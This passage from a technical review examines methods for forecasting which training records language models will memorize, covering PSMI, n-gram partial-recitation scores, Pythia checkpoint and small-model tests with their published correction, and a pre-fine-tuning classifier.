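For Mistral on ARC, a strict reading of the rule would have put the pause at epoch 0.4. Dentan and colleagues chose epoch 0.2 because 93.7% was closer to 95%. That choice is sensible, but it departs from the automatic rule in one of five cases. For Mistral and Gemma on MMLU, the loss was already well past the mark at the first checkpoint, so the best moment may have come earlier. The lower limit matters more. In tests at successive checkpoints, the forecasts became useful only once the median loss had fallen a long way, because until then the model had not learned enough for a poor fit to be informative.

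The choice of layer matters less. In the first version, layers from about the 20th onwards worked for MMLU and ARC, but only the last few of the 32 worked for ETHICS, so the last layer was a safe default. The 2025 version also applies the method to an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, and Dentan and colleagues conclude that it can work for vision models trained from scratch, even though these start without the useful representations that the language models had from pretraining.

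### Fragments before whole passages

Classification leaves out the kind of leak that most worries the owner of a set of emails or medical notes, which is the model reciting them. For this, Slack and Al Moubayed look for partial recitation. They give the model the start of a training sequence and count how many short runs of consecutive words or word pieces in its output also occur in the true continuation. A run of $n$ tokens is an n-gram. If $G_n$ is the set of n-grams in the model's output that match and $T_n$ the set of n-grams in the true text, the score for one sequence is roughly

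$$M = \frac{|G_4| + |G_5| + |G_6|}{|T_4| + |T_5| + |T_6|}$$

They use runs of 4, 5 and 6 tokens and continuations of 20 tokens. Each run must match exactly but can appear anywhere in the output.

A continuation of 20 different tokens contains 48 runs of four to six tokens: 17 of four, 16 of five and 15 of six. If the model gets only the first ten tokens right, 18 of the 48 runs match, so the score is 38%. If it leaves out the tenth token and otherwise continues correctly, 33 runs match and the score is 69%. A token-by-token comparison would give the second output only 45%, because everything after the gap is shifted by one place. The n-gram score therefore picks up stored text that a strict comparison would miss. A full verbatim match still requires all 20 tokens in order.

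Slack and Al Moubayed tested eight models, which were Pythia in four sizes from 1.4 to 12 billion parameters, Llama 2 with 7 billion, Llama 3 with 8 and 70 billion, and Mistral with 7 billion. They trained each model for up to eight epochs on at most 5,000 records from one of eleven datasets, which included news summaries, medical questions and general instructions. After every epoch, they prompted the model with 12, 16 or 20 tokens from the training records and recorded both scores. They trained once with the task instructions (instruction tuning) and once without them (domain adaptation).

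Without measures to prevent memorization, the share of records with a verbatim match reached 12% for Pythia 2.8B, 22% for Pythia 12B and 26% for Llama 3 70B, averaged over question answering, summarization and instruction following. Much of this memorization happened in the first few epochs, often before the model performed best on held-out data. Fine-tuning may not have caused all of it, because Slack and Al Moubayed do not describe filtering out text that the models could already reproduce before fine-tuning, a step that Borkar and colleagues took.

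Slack and Al Moubayed tested whether a model's recall of fragments is an early sign that it will memorize the whole sequence. They took the sequences that a model first recited in full at epoch $t+1$ and looked up their n-gram scores at epoch $t$. The median score was clearly above the average for sequences that the model never memorized, at most epochs and in all four groups of datasets. The gap was widest for summaries and instructions and narrower for classification and question answering. It was also wider without task instructions, and it grew with model size.

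In Pythia 1.4B, unlike in the larger models, sequences memorized later in training tended to have lower scores one epoch before they were memorized. Slack and Al Moubayed call this unexpected and do not explain it. For a small model, a threshold that works in the second epoch could miss more of the sequences memorized in the sixth or seventh.

The signal also depends on how much of the model is trained. When Slack and Al Moubayed updated only the top layers of Llama 3 8B, training more layers lowered the scores in the first few epochs and raised them later, while the average for never-memorized sequences stayed the same. A threshold set during one kind of fine-tuning may therefore not suit another.

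### How much warning the fragments give

The separation is a difference between groups, and Slack and Al Moubayed report it only in charts, without precision or recall. The charts show the full range of scores for sequences that the models eventually memorized, but only an average for the others. By definition, a developer who set the threshold at the median for a given epoch would catch half of the sequences memorized in the next. The number of false alarms would depend on how many of the other sequences also score that high, which the average doesn't show.

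High scores shortly before a full match are partly to be expected, because a model that is about to get 20 tokens right will often get 15 of them right first. A forecaster needs to know how many half-recited sequences never become complete. Slack and Al Moubayed come closest to measuring this in a separate analysis of 500 phrases from each of several categories of text. In most categories, many phrases had an above-average fragment score before the model recited them in full, most clearly in code. This gives some indication of how many memorized phrases have high scores beforehand, but not of how many high-scoring phrases the model never recites in full.

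The signal has been shown to appear one epoch before memorization, which leaves time to stop training or remove a record before the next pass. Slack and Al Moubayed use the average score to decide when to stop. But if the model memorizes a sequence during the first epoch, the sequence already matches in full at the first check, too late for a warning. There could be many such sequences, because much memorization happens early. Checking more often would help, but each check requires generating text for every record. Each prompt also tests only one stretch of 20 tokens, so it can miss a name or phone number elsewhere in a long record.

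### Different records, different dangers

PSMI and the n-gram score are likely to flag different records. PSMI flags questions whose answer doesn't fit the patterns learned so far, for example because the question is unusual or the label is wrong. The n-gram score flags text that is easy to continue. Slack and Al Moubayed found the highest risk in medical text, questions and lists of names, and suggest that repeated templates give the model many identical phrases to learn. A medical form could therefore get a high n-gram score from its standard wording alone.

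Revealing that a record was in the dataset can be harmful in itself if, for example, the dataset consists of patients with a particular disease, while a verbatim match also reveals the record's text. A developer worried about both risks would need both checks, and nobody has yet measured how much the records flagged by each check overlap on the same fine-tuning run.

The evidence that PSMI can forecast memorization is stronger than the evidence for Slack and Al Moubayed's signal, because Dentan and colleagues fixed the threshold in advance and reported how many memorized records it identified and how many records it wrongly flagged. Slack and Al Moubayed tested more models and a more direct kind of leak. They showed that a signal exists but did not establish how well it identifies individual records.

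Neither method has been shown to work in pretraining. PSMI needs one label per record from a short list of options, whereas a language model in pretraining predicts thousands of tokens per sequence, each from a vocabulary of tens of thousands. Dentan and colleagues suggest that the method might be adapted to next-token prediction. The rule for when to pause would also need to change. A model that begins by guessing evenly among 50,000 tokens has a loss of 10.8, and a 95% fall would bring this to 0.54. At that loss, the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gives to the correct tokens would be about 58%, and large language models do not come close to this on varied web text.

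The n-gram score has no such problem with labels, but it gives its warning between epochs, and most pretraining has only one. Even for text that recurs within that epoch, a single threshold might not work throughout. *Position*, by Biderman and colleagues, cites evidence that language models absorb new text most readily about 10% to 20% of the way through pretraining, so the same n-gram score could mean different things at different points in the run.

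## The case against: early checkpoints miss half of what is memorized later

An early warning would be most useful in pretraining, where a run is too expensive to repeat. Biderman and colleagues tested the most direct forecast, that the finished model will reproduce whatever a partly trained one already can. The finished model had memorized nearly all the sequences this forecast flagged, but the forecast from the earliest checkpoint missed half of the sequences the finished model had memorized.

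### The Pythia test

For this test, the researchers had to know exactly which sequences a model had been trained on by each checkpoint. Few models made this possible in 2023. Some of the BLOOM models had only three intermediate checkpoints, and Cerebras-GPT had none. The exception was Pythia, a family of models that the research group EleutherAI built for studying training (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, *Pythia*, 2023). The models come in eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, and all of them were trained on the same text in the same order, taken from the Pile, a public collection of English documents. Each training step used 1,024 sequences, and the developers saved 154 checkpoints of every model.

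Biderman and colleagues used seven of these checkpoints, taken after 23, 44, 65, 85, 105, 126 and 146 million sequences, the last being the finished model. They ran their 32-token test of verbatim memorization at each checkpoint and counted every exact match as a forecast of memorization in the finished model. The test has no threshold to tune, but it covers only the first 64 of the 2,049 tokens in each sequence.

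They scored every checkpoint on the same 23 million sequences, the only ones the model had trained on by the first checkpoint. If they had used the whole dataset, recall would have risen at later checkpoints simply because the model had trained on more of the data.

### What each checkpoint catches

The corrected results for the 12-billion-parameter model are as follows:

| Sequences seen | Share of the run | Precision | Recall |
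|---|---|---|---|
| 23 million | 16% | 0.918 | 0.500 |
| 44 million | 30% | 0.915 | 0.575 |
| 65 million | 45% | 0.913 | 0.641 |
| 85 million | 58% | 0.911 | 0.711 |
| 105 million | 72% | 0.916 | 0.809 |
| 126 million | 86% | 0.943 | 0.916 |

Of every 1,000 early sequences that the finished model memorizes, a forecast from the first checkpoint identifies 500. It also wrongly flags about 45 others. The forecast identifies 809 at 105 million sequences and 916 at 126 million, but by then only 14% of the computation is left to save.

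The result is worse for 1,000 memorized sequences spread evenly over the whole dataset. Only about 158 of them would be among the first 23 million sequences, and the first checkpoint would identify 79 of those. It gives no forecast for the 842 that come later.

This is still a good forecast by ordinary standards. The finished model memorized 1.62% of all sequences, so a precision of 0.918 is more than 50 times what a random list would achieve. But a developer mainly wants to know that a sensitive sequence won't be memorized. If the base rate is the same for early sequences, finding that a sequence isn't memorized at the first checkpoint lowers the chance that the finished model will memorize it from 1.6% to about 0.8%. Biderman and colleagues conclude that it is easier to guarantee that a model will memorize a sequence than that it won't.

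The forecast is more useful for warning that a model will memorize some of a set of sensitive records than for identifying which ones. Suppose the finished model will memorize ten of them, and the first checkpoint has an independent 50% chance of flagging each. The chance that it flags at least one is then about 99.9%. Real misses are unlikely to be fully independent, but the developer would probably still learn that the run has a problem. On average, the checkpoint would identify only about half of the records that the model will memorize.

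Results were similar in two related models. For the 6.9-billion-parameter model, recall rose from 0.513 at the first checkpoint to 0.918 at 126 million sequences. In an appendix, Biderman and colleagues repeat the test on a 12-billion-parameter model trained on a version of the Pile without near-duplicates, and recall rose from 0.523 to 0.920.

A model can start to recite a sequence long after training on it, possibly because copies of the text appear later in the data or because the model gets better at that kind of text. The test without near-duplicates cannot distinguish between these explanations, because the model in that test went through its smaller dataset one and a half times and probably saw some of the early sequences twice.

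Part of the disagreement between checkpoints may also come from borderline sequences, where a single token decides whether the match is exact. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* sampled sequences that Biderman and colleagues had listed as memorized and could not reproduce 10% to 20% of them. Only a small fraction of the tokens differed, probably because of slight numerical differences between computer systems. This noise is too small to explain why early checkpoints miss half of what is memorized later.

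### Smaller models as a forecast

A developer could also train a small model on the full dataset and assume that the large model will memorize the same sequences. The small model sees every sequence, so the developer can make predictions for the whole dataset. The next table shows how well each smaller Pythia model predicted what the 12-billion-parameter model memorized. Its compute figures are based on the rule that computation is proportional to parameters times tokens.

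| Parameters | Cost relative to the 12B run | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million | 0.6% | 0.956 | 0.197 |
| 160 million | 1.3% | 0.948 | 0.289 |
| 410 million | 3.4% | 0.940 | 0.401 |
| 1.0 billion | 8% | 0.931 | 0.512 |
| 1.4 billion | 12% | 0.926 | 0.554 |
| 2.8 billion | 23% | 0.909 | 0.658 |
| 6.9 billion | 58% | 0.884 | 0.795 |

Small models predict a large model's memorization much as early checkpoints do. Precision is high and recall is low, because the large model memorizes most of what the small ones do and much more. Even the model with 6.9 billion parameters misses a fifth of the memorized sequences, and training it takes more than half the compute of the full run. When Biderman and colleagues required a match twice as long, recall fell further, to 0.140 for the smallest predictor and 0.775 for the largest.

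Small models predict average memorization better than they predict which individual sequences will be memorized. *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (Lesci, Meister and colleagues, 2024) measured how strongly Pythia models memorized groups of sequences from different points in training. Models as small as 410 million parameters predicted the pattern in the 12-billion-parameter model. But the 410-million-parameter model catches only 40% of the individual sequences in the recall test. A developer can therefore use a small model to learn roughly when memorization will be strong, but not to reliably identify which records it will affect.

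### What a given budget buys

The two tables allow a rough comparison of recall for a given amount of computation. Training the one-billion-parameter model in full takes about half as much computation as reaching the first checkpoint of the 12-billion-parameter model, and recall is about the same (0.512 against 0.500). With 58% of the computation needed to train the 12-billion-parameter model in full, a developer can either train the 6.9-billion-parameter model to completion, for a recall of 0.795, or train the larger model on 85 million sequences, for a recall of 0.711. The small-model figures are not restricted to the first 23 million sequences, so slight differences mean little.

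Biderman and colleagues made this comparison systematically by plotting recall against the computation used, for models of every size at several stages of training. The results did not follow the straight line on a logarithmic scale that they had expected from most research on how models change with size. Below about 1% of the full computation budget, larger test models gave better forecasts than smaller ones trained with the same computation. Above 1%, size made no difference until about 10%, when the smallest model that could use all the available computation gave the best forecast.

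For budgets above 1%, they therefore advise using the smallest test model that can use up the budget without training on more tokens than the final run. With a 12% budget, for example, a developer would train a 1.4-billion-parameter model to the end instead of stopping the 12-billion-parameter model early.

However, the comparison at equal computation overstates how much computation an early checkpoint adds for a developer who expects to restart rarely. If the checkpoint shows no problem, training continues, and the computation was needed anyway. A small test model always takes extra computation, although the developer may find a use for the model. If one run in four had to be restarted after the first checkpoint, the expected loss would be 4% of the full computing budget, compared with 12% for a 1.4-billion-parameter test model.

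### The correction

In the first version of the study, from April 2023, Biderman and colleagues concluded instead that early checkpoints were a reliable forecast and that small models were not. Its table for the 12-billion-parameter model had the same numbers with precision and recall swapped, so the first checkpoint appeared to have a precision of 0.500 and a recall of 0.918. With those figures, it would have caught 918 of every 1,000 memorized sequences and raised 918 false alarms, which would suit a developer who cares most about avoiding misses.

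The revised version, published at the NeurIPS conference later that year, has the corrected table. Biderman and colleagues blame an error in their analysis code and conclude that neither method is reliable unless it uses a sizable fraction of the final run's computation. They also changed their advice on test models, which was originally to train as large a model as possible for a small number of steps.

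Other results in the first version conflicted with its table. One chart followed the sequences memorized at the first checkpoint and showed that the large model could still recite about 90% of them at the next checkpoint and a higher share by the end. The share it can recite at the end is the precision of the forecast, which the table listed as 0.500. The correlations between checkpoints could not reveal the mistake, because the correlation between two lists is the same whichever list is the forecast. When memorization is rare, the correlation is roughly the square root of precision times recall, which is 0.68 at the first checkpoint in both versions of the table.

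The first version also greatly understates the risk that a sequence not memorized at the first checkpoint will be memorized by the end of training. It reports that this happened to 0.078% of sequences in the 12-billion-parameter model. With a recall of one half and a base rate of 1.62%, the share should be about 0.8%, ten times as high.

The old conclusion, that checkpoints are better predictors than smaller models, still circulates. EleutherAI's website carries the original abstract, in which Biderman and colleagues make this claim. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* cites the study as evidence that memorization is predictable during pretraining. Even Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) repeat the claim in one passage of *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*, a position paper on how models change during training, although they call the method insufficient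 in another. Borkar and colleagues summarize the corrected finding. The NeurIPS text contains the correction, so it is the better version to cite.

### Putting sensitive data first

Biderman and colleagues based their suggestion to put sensitive text early in training on the Pythia project's finding that a sequence's position in the training order does not affect whether the model memorizes it.

Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues had expected the opposite. They thought that a model would memorize late data more, because it had less time to absorb it into more general knowledge. To test this, they counted the memorized sequences in successive batches of 512. If memorized sequences turn up at a constant rate $\lambda$ per batch, independently of one another, the probability of finding $k$ of them in a batch follows the Poisson distribution:

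$$P(k) = \frac{\lambda^k e^{-\lambda}}{k!}$$

For the 12-billion-parameter model, $\lambda$ is about 8. The counts closely matched this distribution. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues concluded that moving data to the beginning or end of training would not reduce memorization, but moving it to the beginning would let developers check sooner whether the model had memorized it.

This is a weak test for a gradual trend, because the distribution of counts does not depend on the order of the batches. If the expected number rose steadily by about a fifth over the run, from 7.5 to 9.1, the variance of the counts would be less than 3% above the Poisson value. That difference would be hard to see in a chart comparing the two distributions.

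Lesci and colleagues did find an effect of order in the same family of models. Their method compares a group of training sequences with sequences the model never trained on. If $Y_c$ is the average log-likelihood (the logarithm of the probability the model gives to a text) at checkpoint $c$, and the model trained on the group at step $g$, the estimated memorization is

$$\hat\tau_{g,c} = \left(Y_c^{\text{trained}} - Y_{g-1}^{\text{trained}}\right) - \left(Y_c^{\text{unseen}} - Y_{g-1}^{\text{unseen}}\right)$$

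If the log-likelihood of the trained group rises by 5 from just before step $g$ to checkpoint $c$, and that of unseen sequences rises by 3, the effect of training on the group is 2. At the end of the first epoch, this effect was strongest for the groups the model had seen last, and for many earlier groups it was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. Lesci and colleagues suggest that the large parameter updates early in training overwrite what the model has just learned, while the smaller updates near the end preserve more of it.

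They attribute the conflict with the Pythia result to differences in measures and statistical methods. An average over thousands of sequences can reveal traces of memorization far too faint for the model to recite the text. But the choice of measure probably doesn't fully explain the conflict, because *LLM360* (2023) used the same 32-token test on Amber, a different model with 7 billion parameters, and found that its checkpoints memorized the most recent data much more than earlier data. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) also reports stronger memorization of recent examples, both in Pythia and in the OLMo family of open models. In their position paper, Biderman, Khan and colleagues accept that this later work confirmed the original hypothesis.

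Putting sensitive data first is still good advice. The original reason was that it allows an early test, but a better one is that it probably makes lasting memorization less likely, which is why Lesci and colleagues recommend it. The early test would still miss some memorized sequences, because the recall of 0.500 comes from sequences at the very start of the run, where the advice would put the sensitive ones.

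### An open problem

Biderman, Khan and colleagues write that "the core question is still open" when it comes to predicting which specific sequences a large model will memorize. They think a theory that could answer it would have to account for at least three things: how much unused capacity the model has, how well it already handles language, and what other data competes for the same capacity. An exact-match test at one checkpoint doesn't directly measure any of these.

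LLM360 provides some evidence from Amber, a model outside the Pythia family. The sets of sequences that Amber could recite at different checkpoints were strongly correlated, but without precision or recall, the correlation does not show how many sequences an early checkpoint would miss. Later work has examined other signals, including the loss and gradients of partly trained Pythia models and measurements taken before fine-tuning begins.

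## The case for predicting before training starts

Borkar and colleagues take their measurements from the base model (the pretrained model before any fine-tuning), so they need no partial run of the target model. A developer can therefore rank the records before deciding which ones to train on.

The method still needs one complete fine-tuning run, but that run can use other data. It provides examples of memorized and non-memorized sequences, which the developer uses to train a classifier to tell the two apart from measurements of the base model. The developer can then apply the classifier to new data.

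### Six measurements

| Feature | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Zlib entropy | Size of the text after compression with the zlib program |
| Perplexity | How badly the base model predicts the text (the exponential of its average loss per token) |
| Loss variance | How unevenly the loss is spread over the tokens |
| Gradient norm | How strongly the sequence pulls on the model's parameters |
| Absolute one-step loss change | How far one training step on the sequence lowers its loss |
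| Relative one-step loss change | The same fall as a share of the starting loss |

The last two features come from a small experiment on each sequence. The researchers take a single training step on that sequence alone, measure its loss again, and discard the changed parameters. Every sequence therefore starts from the same base model. The absolute change is

$$\Delta\ell(x) = \ell(\theta; x) - \ell\left(\theta - \eta\,\nabla_\theta \ell(\theta; x);\; x\right)$$

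Here $\theta$ stands for the base model's parameters, $\eta$ is a step size of 0.00002, and $\ell$ is the average loss on the 50 tokens that the finished model would have to reproduce. If one step lowers the loss from 1.27 to 1.17, the absolute change is 0.10 and the relative change is 8%.

This is in effect a loss trace one step long. The method uses the earliest possible training signal and measures it for each sequence in isolation, whereas each step in the real fine-tuning runs used at least 1,024 sequences.

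The six features also overlap. For a very small step, the fall in loss is approximately $\eta$ times the square of the gradient norm, so the absolute change in loss adds little information beyond the gradient norm.

### How well the classifier separates sequences

Borkar and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia 1.4B, Qwen-2.5 1.5B and Llama-3.2 1B for one epoch on each of six datasets, with a million 128-token sequences per dataset. They applied their 50-token recitation test, excluding sequences that the base model could already recite. For the main test they also removed near-duplicates, because repetition is a known cause of memorization and they wanted to know whether the features could predict memorization from other causes.

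The classifier combines many small decision trees, each of which corrects the errors of the earlier ones. Its training data had three non-memorized sequences for every memorized one. The next table gives its ROC-AUC for Pythia on sequences that were not in the classifier's training data.

| Dataset | Base rate | Zlib entropy only | Loss features only | Gradient features only | All six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
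| FineWeb (web text) | 0.015% | 0.615 | 0.962 | 0.996 | 0.997 |
| PG-19 (books) | 0.053% | 0.603 | 0.995 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| OpenWebMath (mathematics) | 0.31% | 0.738 | 0.927 | 0.950 | 0.983 |
| The Stack (code) | 2.56% | 0.633 | 0.897 | 0.932 | 0.944 |
| WildChat (chatbot conversations) | 4.09% | 0.777 | 0.865 | 0.822 | 0.900 |
| Enron (company emails) | 4.59% | 0.657 | 0.970 | 0.980 | 0.985 |

Compressibility alone predicts memorization poorly. The two kinds of features that use the model do much better, and about equally well. The standard deviation of the combined score was at most 0.004 over three fine-tuning runs with different random seeds. The other two models, Qwen and Llama, gave similar results on most datasets, but their scores were lowest on emails, at 0.892 for Qwen and 0.850 for Llama.

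### What an inspection budget finds

For a more practical test, the researchers ranked a fresh million sequences from the same source, fine-tuned on them, and checked how many memorized sequences were near the top. They left duplicates in, as a developer's data would have them. Enron was too small for this test. These are the results for Pythia:

| Dataset | Recall, top 0.5% | Recall, top 1% | Recall, top 10% | Precision, top 1% |
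|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb | 89.1% | 94.6% | 100.0% | 0.9% |
| PG-19 | 95.5% | 97.9% | 99.8% | 6.1% |
| OpenWebMath | 43.8% | 73.5% | 92.1% | 10.7% |
| The Stack | 18.5% | 32.8% | 75.3% | 46.0% |
| WildChat | 4.2% | 7.2% | 37.5% | 28.2% |

On FineWeb, the percentages imply that the model memorized about 92 sequences. A reviewer who read the top 5,000 would find 82 of them, but would also read 60 non-memorized sequences for each one found. On WildChat, a reviewer who read the top 10,000 would find about 2,800 memorized sequences and miss about 36,000.

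Some of this gap is unavoidable, because when a model memorizes 4% of its data, the top 1% of any ranking can contain at most a quarter of the memorized sequences. But the top 1% of the WildChat ranking contains less than a third of that maximum, and the top 20% contains only 56% of what the model memorizes.

High recall on web text also doesn't show that a classifier will find private information. Borkar and colleagues print randomly chosen examples of memorized FineWeb sequences, including cookie notices, legal disclaimers, Bible verses and a passage from the Declaration of Independence. A classifier that reliably finds such text may do worse on a patient's address, and the test does not score private information separately.

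Precision also needs care, because it depends on how common memorized sequences are in the test set. In *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models*, Borkar, Chadha and colleagues (2026) predicted memorization in distillation, where a small model learns to imitate a larger one. Using only zlib entropy and the larger model's perplexity, they found every memorized sequence in the test set with 99.4% precision. That test set had three non-memorized sequences for every memorized one, but the small model actually memorized only 706 of a million sequences. At that base rate, the same error rates would give about 2,000 false alarms and a precision of 26%. The larger model had also already trained on the same data, so its perplexity was not strictly a measurement from before training.

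### The price of the forecast

Ranking by the base model's perplexity alone is much simpler because it needs no earlier fine-tuning run. For Pythia, the top 1% by perplexity contained 89.1% of the memorized FineWeb sequences, compared with 94.6% for the full classifier. On WildChat, the two methods performed equally well. The full classifier helped far more on OpenWebMath, where it raised recall from 39.1% to 73.5%, and for Qwen on FineWeb, where it cut the share of missed sequences from 12.7% to 0.8%.

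The gradient features take a lot of computation. Each sequence requires a forward pass, a backward pass to get the gradient, and another forward pass through the changed model. By the usual rules of thumb, this is about as much computation as one epoch of fine-tuning on the same sequences. Borkar and colleagues estimate that over the whole project they used about 1,100 GPU hours for the features and 370 for fine-tuning and testing for memorization.

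A developer planning a single epoch could therefore fine-tune once, test the model for memorization directly, and retrain without the memorized sequences, using a similar amount of computation. Forecasting saves more when training will last several epochs. Measuring perplexity alone takes about a third as much computation as an epoch of training.

### Four routes to memorization

To understand why the one-step change helps, Borkar and colleagues grouped sequences by how well the base model already predicted them and how much they responded to one training step. They compared each sequence's response only with those of sequences whose starting loss was within about 10% of its own. The last three columns of the table show how Pythia's memorized sequences were distributed across these groups.

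| Route | Starting loss per token | Fall in loss, compared with similar sequences | OpenWebMath | The Stack | WildChat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low start | Below 0.1 | Any | 20% | 18% | 6% |
| Faster drop | 0.1 or more | Top quarter | 61% | 44% | 28% |
| Moderate drop | 0.1 or more | Middle half | 16% | 29% | 45% |
| Slower drop | 0.1 or more | Bottom quarter | 3% | 9% | 21% |

The base model can already nearly reproduce the sequences that start with a low loss, and the classifier identifies them by that loss. It identifies the sequences whose loss drops faster by their unusually large response to one step. One such sequence, from The Stack, describes a font setting in a plotting program. Its loss started at 1.271 and fell by 0.102, more than that of almost any similar sequence.

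The slower-drop sequences are the hardest to catch because they have neither of these signs. A piece of parser code from The Stack started at 1.424 and fell by only 0.004, a smaller drop than in about three quarters of similar sequences, but the model still memorized it. Before fine-tuning, its measurements looked like those of code the model would not memorize.

WildChat has many such cases. If the response to one step were unrelated to memorization, about 24% of WildChat's memorized sequences would be in the faster group, 47% in the moderate group and 24% in the slower group, and the actual shares are close to that. Once the starting loss is known, the extra step adds little information for classifying these conversations.

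To look for the cause, the researchers counted how often runs of eight tokens from a sequence also occurred in Pythia's pretraining data. Sequences with a low start had by far the most overlap, and on most datasets the faster-drop sequences came next. Overlap with the pretraining data seems to affect how easily the model learns a sequence.

Whether the model memorizes the sequence seems to depend more on repetition within the fine-tuning data. Memorized sequences were matched with non-memorized ones that had a similar starting loss and response. Among slower-drop sequences in WildChat, the memorized ones had a median of 5,600 matching eight-token runs elsewhere in the fine-tuning data, compared with 84 for the others.

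None of the six features counts this repetition, although a developer could count it without running any model. In a version of the test with duplicates left in, zlib entropy and duplicate counts alone reached an ROC-AUC of 0.960 on WildChat for Pythia, compared with 0.791 for the loss features. Adding those counts would probably improve the poor recall on chat data, but Borkar and colleagues report only ROC-AUC for that version.

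### Other data, other families, other sizes

Needing a labelled run is less of a drawback if the classifier trained on it also works in new settings. For Pythia, classifiers trained on one dataset and tested on another scored between 0.907 and 0.998, except when tested on WildChat, where they scored between 0.765 and 0.849. For Qwen and Llama, the average scores across all pairs of different datasets were 0.916 and 0.876.

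The classifier also transferred between model families, averaging 0.924 compared with 0.964 within a family. Only its rules transfer, so the developer has to measure the features again with the new base model. A list of the sequences that one family memorized would be useless for another. Borkar, Chadha and colleagues trained Pythia, OLMo-2 and Qwen-3 models on the same web text and found no overlap between the sequences that the three families memorized. Different tokenizers may explain some of this, because 50 tokens do not cover the same stretch of text in each family. But text that was easy for one family to predict was hard for the others.

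Larger models memorize most of what smaller models in the same family do. Borkar and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen-2.5 models of five sizes on the same data, and the 14-billion-parameter model memorized 93% to 95% of the sequences that the 0.5-billion-parameter model did. Borkar, Chadha and colleagues had earlier found that the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model memorized 96% of what the 1-billion-parameter one did.

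As in pretraining, the smaller model's list poorly predicts what the larger model will memorize. On The Stack, the larger Qwen model memorized roughly four times as many sequences as the smaller one, so the smaller model's list would contain less than a quarter of them. On FineWeb, it would contain about 6%.

A classifier trained on the small model's results does better than the list, because it can rank sequences that the small model did not memorize. On the 14-billion-parameter model, the classifier scored 0.965 on FineWeb, 0.909 on The Stack and 0.734 on WildChat. Its score on The Stack matches that of a classifier trained on the large model's own results.

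Memorization is still harder to predict in larger models. Even with each model's own labels, the classifier's score on The Stack fell from 0.969 for the smallest model to 0.909 for the largest, and its recall in the top 10% fell from 81.5% to 57.7%. Precision rose, mainly because larger models memorize more, which raises the base rate. In curves fitted to the five models, a tenfold increase in size multiplied the share of memorized sequences by about 2.7 on The Stack and 6.8 on FineWeb.

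### How much of the risk is fixed

A forecast made before training can use only what is already settled. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues, 2026) shows that a good deal may still be unsettled at that point. They fine-tuned models on data containing canaries, which are invented records that each include a secret code, and then checked how highly the model ranked the true code among all 10,000 four-digit codes.

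In one experiment, the model saw certain canaries four times each. Their median true code ranked about 970th when the other canaries also appeared four times, but first when the data included canaries repeated other numbers of times. Timing also mattered. In another model, moving eight appearances from the first fifth of training to the last fifth raised the median code from about 1,040th to 90th. This timing effect could reverse when the step size shrank during training, as it did in the runs of Borkar and colleagues.

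Repetition alone was not enough either. If the user's message contained the code during training, the model learned to copy it, and even after 64 repetitions the median code ranked below 4,000th when the message no longer showed it. When the code was hidden from the message during training, the median code ranked first after 16 repetitions.

These are random codes, which a base model cannot predict, whereas much of the text in the forecasting tests is boilerplate. The results are therefore consistent with the high scores on web text. But phone numbers and passwords are more like these codes, so their risk of being memorized may depend heavily on the rest of the data and on the training order.

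The kind of memorization also matters. Borkar, Chadha and colleagues trained the same model three times with different data orders and found a core of sequences that it reproduced every time. Membership inference is a less stable target. Jebreel and Sánchez found that the pool of records flagged in at least one run kept growing as they added runs, with no sign of levelling off. *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models* (2025) reports similar instability for individual sequences across 64 language models. A method that predicts which sequences a model will reproduce may therefore fail to predict which records membership inference will flag, even on the same data.

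### Starting from random parameters

Biderman, Khan and colleagues want researchers to be able to predict a model's properties before the training run finishes and "ideally before it begins". Borkar and colleagues did not test their method on pretraining because of the computation it would take. A more basic obstacle is that pretraining usually starts from random parameters, so the initial loss carries little information about any particular text, whereas fine-tuning starts from a model that has already learned a great deal of language.

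Gradients measured before training starts have performed poorly on a related task. A 2021 paper on image classifiers, *Deep Learning on a Data Diet*, proposed using the gradient norm in untrained models to decide which training images to discard. Kirsch (2023), in *Does 'Deep Learning on a Data Diet' reproduce?*, could not reproduce the result. The gradient norm mostly tracked the size of the input values, and choosing images by it was no better than choosing at random. It did become useful later in training.

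A more encouraging result comes from Li, Du and colleagues (2025), in *On Support Samples of Next Word Prediction*, who argue that some properties of a sample are intrinsic. Their samples are single predictions, each consisting of a stretch of text $x_i$ and the token $y_i$ that follows it. A language model's last layer has a list of numbers $\theta_v$ for every token $v$ in its vocabulary. Once training has settled, this list is a weighted sum over all $N$ samples:

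$$\theta_v = \frac{1}{2N\lambda}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\mathbf{1}[y_i = v] - p(v \mid x_i)\right)\phi(x_i)$$

Here $\phi(x_i)$ is the model's internal representation of the text, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of a penalty on large parameters. The term in brackets is the sample's weight. A support sample has a weight with an absolute value of at least 0.9 for some token, so the trained model gives the true next token a probability of at most 10%. In a small model trained from scratch, 54% of the 2.37 million samples were support samples.

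Li and colleagues then trained a classifier to recognize support samples from gradients in the untrained model. It was right about 80% of the time, compared with 85% using gradients from the finished model and 54% for labelling everything a support sample. Like the fine-tuning forecast, the classifier needed labels from a completed run, and its 1.9 million labels came from the same run it was predicting.

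Some of this success may come from the next token itself, which the gradient depends on. When the next token was a verb, 86% of samples were support samples, compared with 20% when it was punctuation. Classifiers using only the model's representation of the preceding text, which doesn't depend on the next token, reached about 65%.

Being a support sample is also nearly the opposite of being memorized. Li and colleagues prove that a sample is not a support sample if the model predicts it correctly with more than 50% confidence, and a passage that a model can recite consists largely of such predictions. Forecasting support samples could at best help a developer rule out records, since a model is unlikely to recite a passage if it still gives many of the true tokens a low probability.

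## Does the result depend on which early signal is read?

Early checkpoints of the Pythia models missed half of the sequences that the finished model could recite. These checkpoints may hold no trace yet of what the model will memorize later, or they may hold a trace that a test requiring a perfect 32-token match does not detect. Results from other settings favour the second explanation. Fine-tuned language models reproduce fragments of a text before the whole, and diffusion models copy parts of records before complete ones. Biderman and colleagues also had doubts about their own measure, and suggested that the share of matching tokens might be more natural to track during training.

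### What an exact match leaves out

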